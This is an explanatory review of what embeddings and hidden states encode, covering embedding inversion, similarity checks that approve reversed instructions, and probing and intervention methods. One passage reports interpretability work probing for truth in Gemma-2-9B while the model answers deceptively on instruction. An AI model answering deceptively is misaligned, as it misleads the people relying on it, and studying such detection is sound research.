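In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) tested 29 text embedding models on changes of this kind. Their program converts a sentence into a small graph of who does what to whom, changes one thing in the graph, and turns the result back into a sentence. For example, it can change "The snake bites the tiger" to "The tiger bites the snake". They kept only altered sentences that a separate model judged, with over 90% confidence, to contradict the original. Two people checked 200 of these and found that almost all differed in meaning from the original.

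Each embedding model then compared the original sentence with the altered one and with a true paraphrase. The table shows how often the altered sentence scored at least as high as the paraphrase:

| Change | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| A word replaced by its opposite | 31% |
| Negation added | 29% |
| Roles swapped | 21% |
| A detail removed | 10% |
| A word replaced by a more general one | 9% |

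Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the vectors' positions reflect roles to some extent. But one error in five cases is a lot for a system meant to find facts.

The models did worse when the paraphrases shared fewer words with the original. On a combined score where guessing gives about 0.5, the best model, sentence-t5-large, fell from 0.95 with similarly worded paraphrases to 0.80 with more varied ones, and gtr-t5-large fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Gtr-t5-large is a larger relative of GTR-base, the model whose embeddings Vec2Text used to recover 92% of texts. Apparently, vectors from this family can hold nearly the exact text even though the distances between them are a poor guide to whether two differently worded sentences agree.

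Both models are based on the language model T5, so the difference probably comes from their training. Sentence-T5's training task was judging whether sentences have similar meanings, and GTR's was search. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) provides similar evidence. Among 20 search models, those that embed each text separately as a single vector did badly on negation, except for Sentence-T5. Nearly all models that read both texts together did well.

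Some programs use cosine similarity to check that a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested one such check, which accepted any rewrite with a similarity above 0.60. It accepted all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and each scored at least 0.83. When "withhold the study drug" became "administer the study drug", the similarity was 0.96.

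Across nine embedding set-ups, reversing the meaning of an instruction moved its vector less than rewording it did in all 180 comparisons. Frias attributes this to how people write. Reversing an instruction usually changes a word or two, while rewording it changes most of the words. In Frias's examples, word overlap with the original was 0.72 for reversed sentences and only 0.06 for complete rewordings.

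This makes embeddings look worse than they are. Frias also compared reversals and paraphrases with the same word overlap. The two strongest embedding models scored the paraphrase higher than the reversal 79% to 90% of the time, while the model used in the failed check performed close to chance. These figures rest on only ten pairs per condition, but they suggest that good models capture reversals, though changes in wording usually have a larger effect.

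### How much did the decoder already know?

A decoder that rebuilds a text from a vector also uses its knowledge of language. For example, it can predict "time" after "once upon a" without any information from the vector. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much this knowledge contributes. For each text, they adjusted a single vector until a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reproduced the text from it. They didn't use an embedding model, so the results show what a vector can hold but don't establish what ordinary text embeddings contain.

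The longest book excerpts that the model could reproduce with over 99% accuracy had 1,568 tokens. The vector raised the number of correct tokens by about 1,094, and the model could predict most of the others from the preceding text. With random words, which are much harder to predict, the limit was 792 tokens. The vector reduced the model's total log loss by nearly the same amount in both cases (7% less for random words). It therefore supplied about as much information each time, but that was enough to reproduce about twice as many tokens of book text.

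Knowledge of language alone can't explain Vec2Text's success. If a decoder without the vector could predict one token in three, it would get 32 in a row right about once in two quadrillion attempts. Most of the information that distinguishes one text from another must therefore come from the vector.

A decoder can sometimes infer the direction of a relation from what it learned in training, even if the embedding doesn't preserve it. Given the words "Cleo", "lives", "in" and "Oslo", it can order them correctly without information from the embedding. It can't do this with "Ada", "Ben" and "is the mother of", because both orders are plausible. A high recovery rate on ordinary texts could therefore include many facts whose direction didn't come from the embedding. A better test would use pairs of sentences that differ only in the order of the names and are equally plausible.

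Passwords come closer to such a test, since grammar doesn't help with them. Seputis and Langerak recovered 36% of easy passwords exactly, but only 4% of hard ones, which were longer and often looked random. The few successes on hard passwords must have relied heavily on the vector, but recovery was much better where the text was more predictable.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, found large differences between types of text as well. They trained Vec2Text for three embedding models and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. The table shows the share recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces:

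| Type of text | OpenAI 3-small | Mistral | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions and requests | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General requests | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| The same general requests, reworded | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Computer code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

Many health questions follow a pattern, such as "What are the symptoms of", which may be why they were the easiest to recover. But Elaasar and Lopes didn't run the decoder with a blank vector or with another text's vector, so we can't tell how much of each result came from the embedding. GTR-base also did far worse in their test than in 2023, probably because Elaasar and Lopes used only five corrections and kept one candidate at a time. These percentages therefore depend on the test setup as well as the embedding model.

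A decoder's knowledge can even make the reconstructed text match the vector less closely. The method of Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov includes a correction model that takes several guesses as input, but not the original vector. For GTR embeddings, this model raised token F1, which measures word overlap with the original text, from 32% to 54%, but lowered cosine similarity to the original vector from 0.94 to 0.87.

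### Asking the vector questions

Another way to find out which facts a vector holds is to train a model to answer questions from it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embedding Benchmark*, did this with embeddings of images, so their scores don't carry over directly to text. They gave a small language model only a question and an image's embedding, and trained it to answer questions such as how many objects the image shows or what is written on a sign. The test used 900 questions that another model, Gemini 3 Flash, had answered correctly from the images themselves.

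The seven embedding models scored between 28 and 33 out of 100. A model of moderate size that could see the images scored 84. To find out how much the decoder could guess, Li, Yang and colleagues replaced the embeddings from one of the better models:

| What the decoder received with the question | Score |
|---|---|
| The image's own embedding | 32.9 |
| Another image's embedding | 21.1 |
| A vector of zeros | 20.3 |
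| Nothing (decoder trained on text alone) | 22.0 |

The decoder could therefore score 20 to 22 points without information about the image, and the embedding added only 11 to 13. These controls serve the same purpose as control tasks for probes.

The average also hides large differences between types of image. On photographs of ordinary scenes, the embeddings scored 56 to 63, compared with 82 for the model given the image. They scored 12 to 24 on text in photographs and 11 to 15 on documents such as charts and receipts. The model given the image scored about 86 on both. The embeddings mostly gave access to the general content of a scene, not to exact words and numbers.

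Some of this loss may come from the decoder. A decoder almost three times as large scored about two points higher. In an earlier trial on different questions, increasing the training data from 200,000 conversations to 738,000 raised the score from 48 to 57. Li, Yang and colleagues don't know whether more data would raise it further. The scores are therefore a lower limit on what the vectors contain.

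In a second version of the test, the embedding model received the question along with the image. The best model's score rose from 33 to 66, although its vectors were no larger. But such a vector is of little use for other questions. In four trials, the researchers gave the embedding model one question and the decoder a different one about the same image, and each time the decoder answered the embedding model's question. When asked for a colour in a basketball photograph, it answered "14", a player's number. An embedding can therefore do well on one question because it leaves out most of the other facts.

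Li, Yang and colleagues also compared their findings for five of the models with those models' results on MMEB-V2, a benchmark that tests whether embeddings can be used to pick the right match from a list of candidates.

| Embedding model | MMEB-V2 | Image only | Image and question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 77.8 | 33.2 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 73.3 | 32.9 | 44.9 |
| Embed-RL-2B | 66.8 | 29.2 | 45.9 |
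| UME-R1-2B | 59.7 | 31.2 | 51.5 |
| VLM2Vec-V2 | 57.5 | 29.3 | 46.1 |

With images alone, the same two models took the top two places on both benchmarks, and the other three were too close together for their order to mean much. With image and question together, the rankings differ more clearly. The second-best model on MMEB-V2 came last, while UME-R1 rose from fourth place to second, and the gap between them is too large to be explained by the choice of test questions. However, each score comes from a single training run of a decoder, and another run could change the order. An embedding needs only enough detail to distinguish the right match from the other candidates, so a model can rank well without keeping the number on a chart or the name on a sign.

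## What does a successful probe show about a representation?

The decoders that rebuild texts or answer questions from vectors are language models, so they can get much of their output right without the vector. A linear probe is only a weighted sum of the vector's entries, so any information it adds comes from its training examples. Researchers use probes to look for relations described in a prompt, facts the model learned in training and many other properties. But a probe can score well without detecting the property it was meant to find, and the model may never use the information the probe detects.

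### Training and testing a linear probe

Suppose you want to know whether a model's hidden states show who is the parent in sentences such as "Ada is the parent of Ben" and "Ada is the child of Ben". You run the model on many such sentences, save the hidden state $h$ of the last token, and give each sentence the label 1 if the first person named is the parent and 0 if not. The probe turns each hidden state into a probability that the label is 1:

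$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the number $b$ to lower the average log loss, where the loss for each example is $-\log p$ if its label is 1 and $-\log(1-p)$ if its label is 0. With more than two labels, each label gets its own weights.

If each hidden state has 5,120 numbers, the probe has 5,121 numbers to adjust. With fewer than 5,121 training examples, it can almost always fit all their labels, even random ones, so only its accuracy on new examples is informative.

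Choosing the new examples takes some care. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) probes for the direction of causes with pairs of questions, such as whether smoking causes cancer and whether cancer causes smoking. It keeps both questions of a pair in the same part of the data, because a probe that had memorised "yes" for smoking and cancer would otherwise get the reversed question wrong. Some probes reported in the online discussion of *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* scored below 50% on true and false statements about cities, probably because of a chance imbalance. If a dataset has equal numbers of true and false statements about India, and most of those used for training happen to be true, most of those left for testing must be false.

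### Memorised labels

A probe can also memorise words' labels, which helps it on new sentences because the same words recur. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this with a control task that gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech. For example, "mother" might count as a preposition in every sentence. A probe can get these tags right only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

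They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, using 45 tags and about 40,000 training sentences:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and more than 21 points higher on the random ones, so its small advantage on the real tags is no evidence that the vectors store parts of speech in a nonlinear form. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units barely reduced accuracy and made memorising harder. Dropout, a common way to prevent overfitting, didn't reliably help.

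Layers can also rank differently on selectivity than on accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0). Words are probably easier to recognise from the first layer, which helps with both kinds of tag.

The score on random tags therefore depends on the vectors as well as the probe, which *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises as an objection to control tasks. Its own method got 74% of random tags right, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that the probe learned the task by itself.

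### Correlated properties

In the parent example, the first person named is the parent whenever the sentence contains "parent of", so the probe can succeed by detecting that phrase, without identifying who is whose parent. Control tasks don't reveal this, because the labels are real and the rule the probe has learned predicts them.

One remedy is to compare the probe with a baseline, such as a second probe that is given only the word. But subtracting the baseline's score can hide what the vector adds. Suppose that a text consists of nouns and verbs in equal numbers. Of every 100 words, 90 are always nouns or always verbs, and 10, such as "walk", can be either. A vector contains +1 for "walk" as a noun, −1 for "walk" as a verb, and 0 for all unambiguous words. A probe on this vector classifies the 10 ambiguous words correctly and gets half of the other 90 right by guessing, for a total of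 55. A probe given only the word gets all 90 unambiguous words right and half of the ambiguous ones, for a total of 95. The difference is −40, even though the vector contains exactly the information that the second probe lacks.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the baseline $B$ to both probes:

$$\text{score}(B \text{ and } h) - \text{score}(B \text{ and zeros})$$

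In the example, this gives 100 − 95 = 5, the number of words that the vector rescues from a wrong guess.

One study applied conditional probing to RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. An ordinary comparison with the word embeddings suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the word embeddings fades, while the information that comes from context persists into much deeper layers. Conditioning made no difference for named entities and sentiment.

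A control can also target a particular correlation. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will restore the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. Probes were scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where guessing scores 0.5. The real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

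Both methods require the researcher to have thought of the correlated property in advance.

### How hard the probe has to work

Accuracy also doesn't measure how difficult the property was to extract. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this difficulty as the length of a message. Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has their tags, and she wants to send Bob the tags in as few bits as possible.

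Alice sends the tags to Bob in portions. She sends the first portion without a probe, so each tag, one of 45 possible, takes $\log_2 45$, or about 5.5 bits. After each portion, Alice and Bob train identical probes on all the tags sent so far and use them to compress the next portion. A tag to which the probe gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit at 50% and about 0.01 bits at 99%. The message is short only if the probe learns the rule from few examples.

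The table shows the results for ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units:

| Vectors | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

Sending the tags without a probe would take over 5,000 kilobits. On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, because a word's random tag never changes, while its real tag can depend on the sentence. The random tags still needed a longer message, because the probe had to learn them word by word. On the first layer, the accuracies differed by less than 6 points, but the random tags took more than five times as many bits. Voita and Titov got similar message lengths from ten versions of the probe,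 whereas Hewitt and Liang found that accuracy on random tags depends heavily on the probe's size.

Xu and colleagues deal with capacity differently, by defining usable information relative to a set $V$ of permitted predictors. If two labels are equally common, the uncertainty without the vector is 1 bit. A probe from $V$ with an average log loss of 0.2 bits on new examples then shows that about 0.8 bits are usable. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of $V$ as a hypothesis about how the vector stores the property. Unlike description length, this measure doesn't penalise a probe for needing many examples.

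A more flexible probe can do worse in practice because it has more ways to overfit, even though in theory adding predictors to $V$ can never lower the usable information. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) compared linear probes with small neural networks in 72 settings with 300 examples each. The networks were clearly better in only four settings, and the median difference in AUROC was 0.015 in favor of the linear probes.

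### Predicting the vector from the properties

Probe scores for different properties aren't comparable. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on wav2vec2, a model that turns speech into vectors. At the best layer for each property, the probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound, such as a particular vowel, with 70.3%. The higher speaker score doesn't show that the vectors are mainly about speakers, because the two tasks differ in difficulty and number of labels, and a property can be easy to read even if it barely affects the vector.

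Suppose a vector has two entries. The first is 10 or −10, depending on which of two people is speaking, and the second is 1 or −1, depending on the sound. A probe can read both properties perfectly, but the speaker accounts for 100/101 of the variance.

The encoding probe measures this by working in the opposite direction. It predicts the vectors from the properties with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large coefficients. If each row of $H$ is a hidden state and each row of $Y$ lists the properties of the same moment of speech, the regression looks for the table of coefficients $C$ that minimises

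$$\lVert H - YC \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert C \rVert^2$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The score is the unexplained variance on new data, which is the squared error of the predictions divided by the total variance of the vectors. Shen and colleagues fitted the regression with all the properties, then removed one group of properties, fitted it again and recorded how much the unexplained variance rose. In the two-entry example, it would rise from 0 to 0.99 without the speaker and from 0 to 0.01 without the sound.

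If two properties overlap, removing one raises the error only by the amount the other can't account for. Like conditional probing, this controls for correlations, but it handles many properties at once.

In both wav2vec2 and a version trained further to transcribe speech, speech sounds and acoustic measurements such as pitch each contributed more than the speaker's identity, although the speaker was easier to decode. The pattern reversed in the upper layers of a version trained further to identify speakers. Removing the speaker's identity left almost all of the variance unexplained, while removing the speech sounds hardly changed anything. An ordinary probe could still read speech sounds from those layers much better than chance.

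Shen and colleagues also tested whether models represent grammar or only the words that tend to have a certain grammatical role. In the language model BERT and two versions of wav2vec2, removing the grammatical properties from the regression raised the error even when word embeddings remained, so the embeddings didn't account for everything the grammatical properties explained. The word embeddings did contribute more than the grammatical properties.

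Such rankings depend partly on how many numbers describe each property. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word embeddings from 100 numbers to 25, the embeddings' contribution fell to about 57% of its original size. They therefore trust comparisons of the same property across models more than these rankings. The number of columns can't explain the result for speakers, though, because the regression had at least 250 columns for speakers, one for each, and only 25 for the acoustic measurements.

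A larger problem is that a property can explain more of the variance in a representation without being more important to the model. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to compute two properties of its input, one simple and one complicated. The network learned both perfectly and used the same kind of linear readout for each. Yet in the layer just before the output, the simple property explained over 50% of the variance and the complicated one about 5%. This gap arose partly because networks tend to learn simple properties first, and it narrowed when the network was trained on the complicated property first.

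### Readable but unused, used but unreadable

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers change the hidden state and watch the output. One method removes the direction $w$ that a probe found:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

The new hidden state has a dot product of zero with $w$, so the probe gives the same answer for every input. If the model then gets worse at a task that needs the property, that is evidence it was using this direction. Another method, activation patching, copies all or part of a hidden state from the model's run on one input into its run on another.

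*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compares probes with patching in a vision transformer trained to count up to ten black shapes, which it does without error. The model cuts an image into patches and computes a hidden state for each. An extra token, called CLS, gathers information from the patches, and the model computes its answer from that token.

They took an image with two shapes, A and B, and made a copy without B. In the middle layers, copying A's hidden state from the first image into the run on the second changed the answer from 1 to 2. Shape A is the same in both images, so its hidden state must contain something about the rest of the image. But linear probes could barely read the count from such states:

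| Hidden state | Can a probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes, middle layers | Poorly | Yes |
| Shapes, final layers | Yes, over 90% | No |
| CLS, middle layers | Yes, over 90% | No |
| CLS, final layers | Yes | Yes |

Further tests suggest why the first row looks contradictory. When Huang and Chang copied a rectangle's state from an image of three shapes into an image of the rectangle alone, the answer rose to 2 but never to 3. The state may hold only a rough signal of other shapes, which would affect the answer but not be enough for a probe to give the exact count.

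The second row partly reflects the model's design. After the last layer, information in the patches cannot affect the answer, even if a probe can read it easily. Huang and Chang suggest that a value copied into CLS in the middle layers would be overridden because later layers are still writing the count there. They found these patterns in 20 pairs of images, but with only one trained model.

Language models show similar mismatches. *Causal Tongue-Tie* reports that a linear probe can read the direction of a cause from hidden states even when the model's yes-or-no answers don't express it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few of 16,384 directions, called features. Only 12 of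 the 100 features that best matched the probe's direction were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive.

When Tiwari and colleagues removed features from this overlap, 13% to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers flipped, depending on how many features they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. This comparison favours the overlap, because they had selected those features partly for their influence on the answer. When they chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap shrank, with 12% flipping for the overlap and 8.5% for the probe-only features. The probe-only features therefore had some effect on the model, but less than their weight in the probe suggests.

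Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, found two kinds of mismatch between how strongly models trained on images and text encode a direction and how much they use it. They subtracted the average vector for images from the average vector for text and removed the resulting direction while the models worked on text-only tasks. In BAGEL, a probe using one such direction reached 73% accuracy, but removing the direction did not particularly harm performance on spatial tasks. In Chameleon-7B, a direction accounted for only 0.14% of the hidden states' squared length, measured from their mean, so an encoding probe would have given it almost no weight. Yet removing it cut accuracy on a navigation task by 28 points and slightly raised accuracy on logical expressions.

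### What interventions can get wrong

An intervention can miss a property that the model uses. Zhang and colleagues first estimated the equivalent direction in Chameleon-30B from the model's embedding table and from artificial image tokens, and removing it had no effect. When they estimated it again from real images, they got a different direction, and removing that one hurt navigation far more than logic. The first result had looked like evidence that the larger model didn't use this kind of information.

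The output can also stay the same because the model has another copy of the information or another way to compute the answer, as Barez and colleagues point out. Removing a direction may leave traces of the property elsewhere in the vector.

The opposite error is to credit a property with an effect that something else caused. Removing one direction from BAGEL's image-generation pathway hurt spatial tasks more than logical ones, but it also cut accuracy on a school mathematics test by 54 points. Patching a whole hidden state, as in the counting experiment, copies everything in it, so it can't show which part changed the answer. Testing the model on unrelated tasks and removing random directions of the same size help detect general damage. Tiwari and colleagues also checked that the model still answered "true" or "false" after each intervention.

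A more flexible method of matching hidden states to a proposed explanation brings back the problem of capacity. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result that a complex enough mapping can make even a randomly initialised network appear to carry out a chosen computation.

### When a probe finds nothing

A failed probe may be looking for the right property in the wrong form. Suppose that a hidden state records two things about a sentence: $x_1$ is 1 if Ben comes first, and $x_2$ is 1 if the sentence uses "child of" instead of "parent of". Together they determine who is the parent:

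| Sentence | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Is Ben the parent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada is the parent of Ben | 0 | 0 | No |
| Ben is the parent of Ada | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Ada is the child of Ben | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Ben is the child of Ada | 1 | 1 | No |

Ben is the parent when exactly one of the two numbers is 1. This pattern is called exclusive-or, or XOR, and no straight line can separate its "yes" points from its "no" points, as *Comparing Classical and Quantum Variational Classifiers on the XOR Problem* (2026) explains. A linear probe would need weights for which

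$$b < 0, \quad w_1 + b > 0, \quad w_2 + b > 0, \quad w_1 + w_2 + b < 0$$

Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$, but adding the first and last gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b < 0$, so no such weights exist.

The best straight line gets three of the four sentences right, but ordinary training doesn't find it. If all four sentences are equally common, Ben is the parent half the time whatever the value of $x_1$, and the same is true of $x_2$. Log loss is then lowest when both weights are zero and the probe gives Ben a 50% probability of being the parent in every sentence, so the usable information for linear probes is 0 bits.

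A network with two hidden units reads the answer perfectly:

$$\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2) - 2\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

The result is 0 when both numbers are 0, 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 2 − 2 = 0 when both are 1. For this kind of predictor, the same vector has 1 bit of usable information. A later layer of the model could do the same calculation and store the result along a separate direction, where a linear probe would find it.

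Real models seem to make many such combinations partly readable. A possible explanation, suggested in the discussion of *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, is that a model computes one property slightly differently when another is present, which leaves a trace that a probe can detect. *Compressed Computation* (2025) found that a linear readout could recover the exclusive-or of two inputs from a small artificial network, but only with much larger weights than it needed for a single input. A probe with a penalty on large weights may therefore miss the exclusive-or.

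Trying a nonlinear probe as well as a linear one makes a negative result more convincing, though not conclusive. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) looked for spatial relations in caption vectors from CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in the same space. A linear probe given only a list of the caption's words scored 0.36 on the study's scale. Neither a linear probe nor a small network reached that score from any layer of CLIP. The network scored only 0.22 on the word list, so it was not always the stronger probe. The study concludes that CLIP's final vector loses the relation rather than storing it in a nonlinear form.

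There are also systems with internal states that no practical probe could read. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. A probe without the key would find nothing in the computer's internal states, even though the computer uses the data at every step.

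## Can relations described in a prompt be read from hidden states?

Rebuilding a graph is harder than reading a single property such as a word's part of speech, because a probe has to find many links at once, each with a type and a direction. Invented facts make a clean test because the model can't have learned them in training. If a prompt describes a family that doesn't exist, any trace of its relations in the hidden states must come from the prompt.

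### A syntax tree in the distances

The method comes from research on grammar. A syntax tree links the words of a sentence. In "The cat chases the mouse", "chases" has one link to "cat" and another to "mouse", so the two animals are two steps apart. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a matrix $B$ that turns hidden states into points whose squared distances match the number of steps $d_{ij}$ between words $i$ and $j$:

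$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 \approx d_{ij}$$

Training adjusts $B$ on sentences with known trees. For a new sentence, a program computes all the distances and joins the words into the tree with the smallest total distance.

Squaring the distances makes an exact fit possible. If every link is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others, then by Pythagoras's theorem two words three links apart have a squared distance of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. In practice, using more than 64 or 128 dimensions brought no further gain.

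Hewitt and Manning scored the trees by the share of links that were correct. They also computed the rank correlation between true and predicted distances, which is 1 if both put the word pairs in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Vectors | Rank correlation | Links right |
|---|---|---|
| None (each word linked to the next) | 0.58 | 49% |
| Word vectors passed through an untrained network | 0.73 | 60% |
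| ELMo, first layer | 0.83 | 77% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 0.86 | 82.5% |

The gap between the second row and the last two shows that the probe can't learn to build good trees from just any vectors.

Distances are the same in both directions, so Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe to find which of two linked words depends on the other. It makes the squared length of a word's vector match the number of steps from the root of the tree, which is "chases" in the example. The deeper word is the dependent one. But neither probe records the type of a link. In "The mouse chases the cat", both nouns are again one step below the verb, so even perfect probes would give the two sentences the same tree.

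### Adding types and directions

*A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) added the missing information with a polar probe, which also uses the direction of the difference between two vectors. In three language models, it recovered 61% to 70% of grammatical links with the right type and direction. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues, 2026) then applied the probe to the meaning of a text.

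For two entities $i$ and $j$, the probe computes

$$\delta_{ij} = B(h_j - h_i)$$

The length of $\delta_{ij}$ should show how closely the two are linked, and its direction should show the relation type. Each type $r$ has a prototype vector $p_r$, which training adjusts together with $B$. The loss is $L_s + 5L_a$, where

$$L_s = 1 - \rho, \qquad L_a = \text{average of } \left(\cos(\delta_{ij}, p_r) - m_{ijr}\right)^2$$

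In the structural loss $L_s$, $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the lengths of the differences and the numbers of links between the entities. The angular loss $L_a$ averages over linked pairs and relation types. The target $m_{ijr}$ is 1 if relation $r$ goes from $i$ to $j$, −1 if it goes from $j$ to $i$, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the family doesn't include Dan, and the probe puts Ada at (0, 0), Ben at (1, 0), Cleo at (2, 0) and Oslo at (2, 1). The prototypes are (1, 0) for "parent of" and (0, 1) for "lives in". Every link points exactly along its prototype, so $L_a = 0$. Linked pairs are 1 unit apart, and all other pairs are farther apart. The rank correlation is 0.98 rather than 1 because Ada and Cleo are 2 units apart and Ben and Oslo are 1.4 units apart, although both pairs are two links apart.

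If Cleo moves to (1.8, 0.6) and Oslo to (1.8, 1.6), the order of the distances doesn't change, so $L_s$ stays the same. But the step from Ben to Cleo is now (0.8, 0.6), which has a cosine of 0.8 with "parent of" and 0.6 with "lives in". The angular loss $L_a$ rises to $(0.2^2 + 0.6^2)/6 \approx 0.07$ because the step has turned partly toward "lives in".

### Five kinds of graph

Diego-Simón and colleagues generated graphs of five kinds: family trees, objects on a grid, people who follow or help each other, variables in order of size, and stops on metro lines. For each kind, they trained a probe on 30 graphs with 20 descriptions each and tested it on 50 new graphs. They shuffled the sentences and chose at random between equivalent wordings, such as "James is the dad of Joseph" and "Joseph is the son of James". Each prompt ended with a list of all the entities. The probe read the hidden states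 of the names in this list, so names close together in the description had no advantage.

In a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, the scores peaked around layers 12 to 15. The rank correlation was about 0.8 for whether a link existed and 0.5 to 0.7 for its type. In the same model with random weights, both correlations were close to zero. Part of the result for families probably comes from first names, which reveal gender and so rule out some relations. Type scores for families were already fairly high in the early layers.

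The type scores may understate how well the readout works. A graph with six entities, two relation types and six links has 60 combinations of an ordered entity pair and a relation type. The target is 1 for six of these combinations, −1 for another six and 0 for the remaining 48. A readout that separated these three groups perfectly would score only about 0.70 if it gave all 60 combinations different values, because the 48 zero targets are tied. This assumes the score includes unlinked pairs, as the published formula implies.

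The probe did worse on larger graphs. Adding two entities cut the type score by more than half for metro maps and for people who follow or help each other. New names also lowered the scores considerably, while new wordings for the relations lowered them less. The training graphs used only 13 names per domain, so the probe had probably adapted to those names to some extent. Even with new names, it did well above chance.

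A probe with about 32 dimensions reached most of the full score, although the model's hidden states have 4,096. Two dimensions were enough to read the relation type for the order of variables.

To find out whether the model uses this code, Diego-Simón and colleagues asked it questions about the graphs. When the probe made larger errors about types, the model tended to give the right answer a lower score. There was no such pattern for errors about whether links existed. They then translated a prototype vector back into the model's own space and added it to the hidden state of the correct entity. In the middle layers, adding the vector raised the probability of the right answer, and subtracting it lowered that probability. General damage to the model would not easily explain why adding and subtracting had opposite effects. But they measured only the probability of the right answer, so the experiment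 doesn't show that the model would answer as if the graph itself had changed.

A model's hidden states can encode relations from a prompt that the model then has trouble using. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), prompts contained random walks through a grid of words. As the walk got longer, the arrangement of the words' hidden states came to resemble the grid, but the models often couldn't use this layout flexibly in a later task.

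### Relations that a difference can't express

Swapping two entities reverses the difference between them, so $\delta_{ji} = -\delta_{ij}$. This suits a one-way relation such as "parent of", but marriage holds both ways and would need a cosine of 1 in both directions. In the training target, the 1 for Ada's marriage to Dan and the −1 for Dan's marriage to Ada sum to 0, the same value as for no relation. TransE has a similar problem, since its training pushes spouses towards the same point. The polar probe can keep Ada and Dan apart and show that they are linked, but it can't show that the link is marriage.

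Ignoring the sign, so that a relation has a line instead of a direction, would work for married couples but not for three siblings. The siblings should all be equally far apart, so they have to form a triangle with equal sides, which point in three different directions. If their mother is also one unit from each of them, the three "mother of" steps are 60 degrees apart, and the best shared prototype has a cosine of only 0.82 with each. Diego-Simón and colleagues therefore gave sibling links no prototype and included them only in the structural loss.

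As in TransE, the order of steps is lost too, so Cleo's mother's father and her father's mother would land on the same point.

Distances in the vector space can rank pairs of metro stations in the wrong order. Suppose two lines cross at right angles. Two stops on different lines, each two stations from the crossing, are four stations apart by metro but only 2.8 units apart in the vector space. The crossing and a stop three stations away are 3 units apart, so the pair that is closer by metro is farther apart in the vector space. Objects on a grid can have the same problem, although Diego-Simón and colleagues class grids as graphs that the code can represent.

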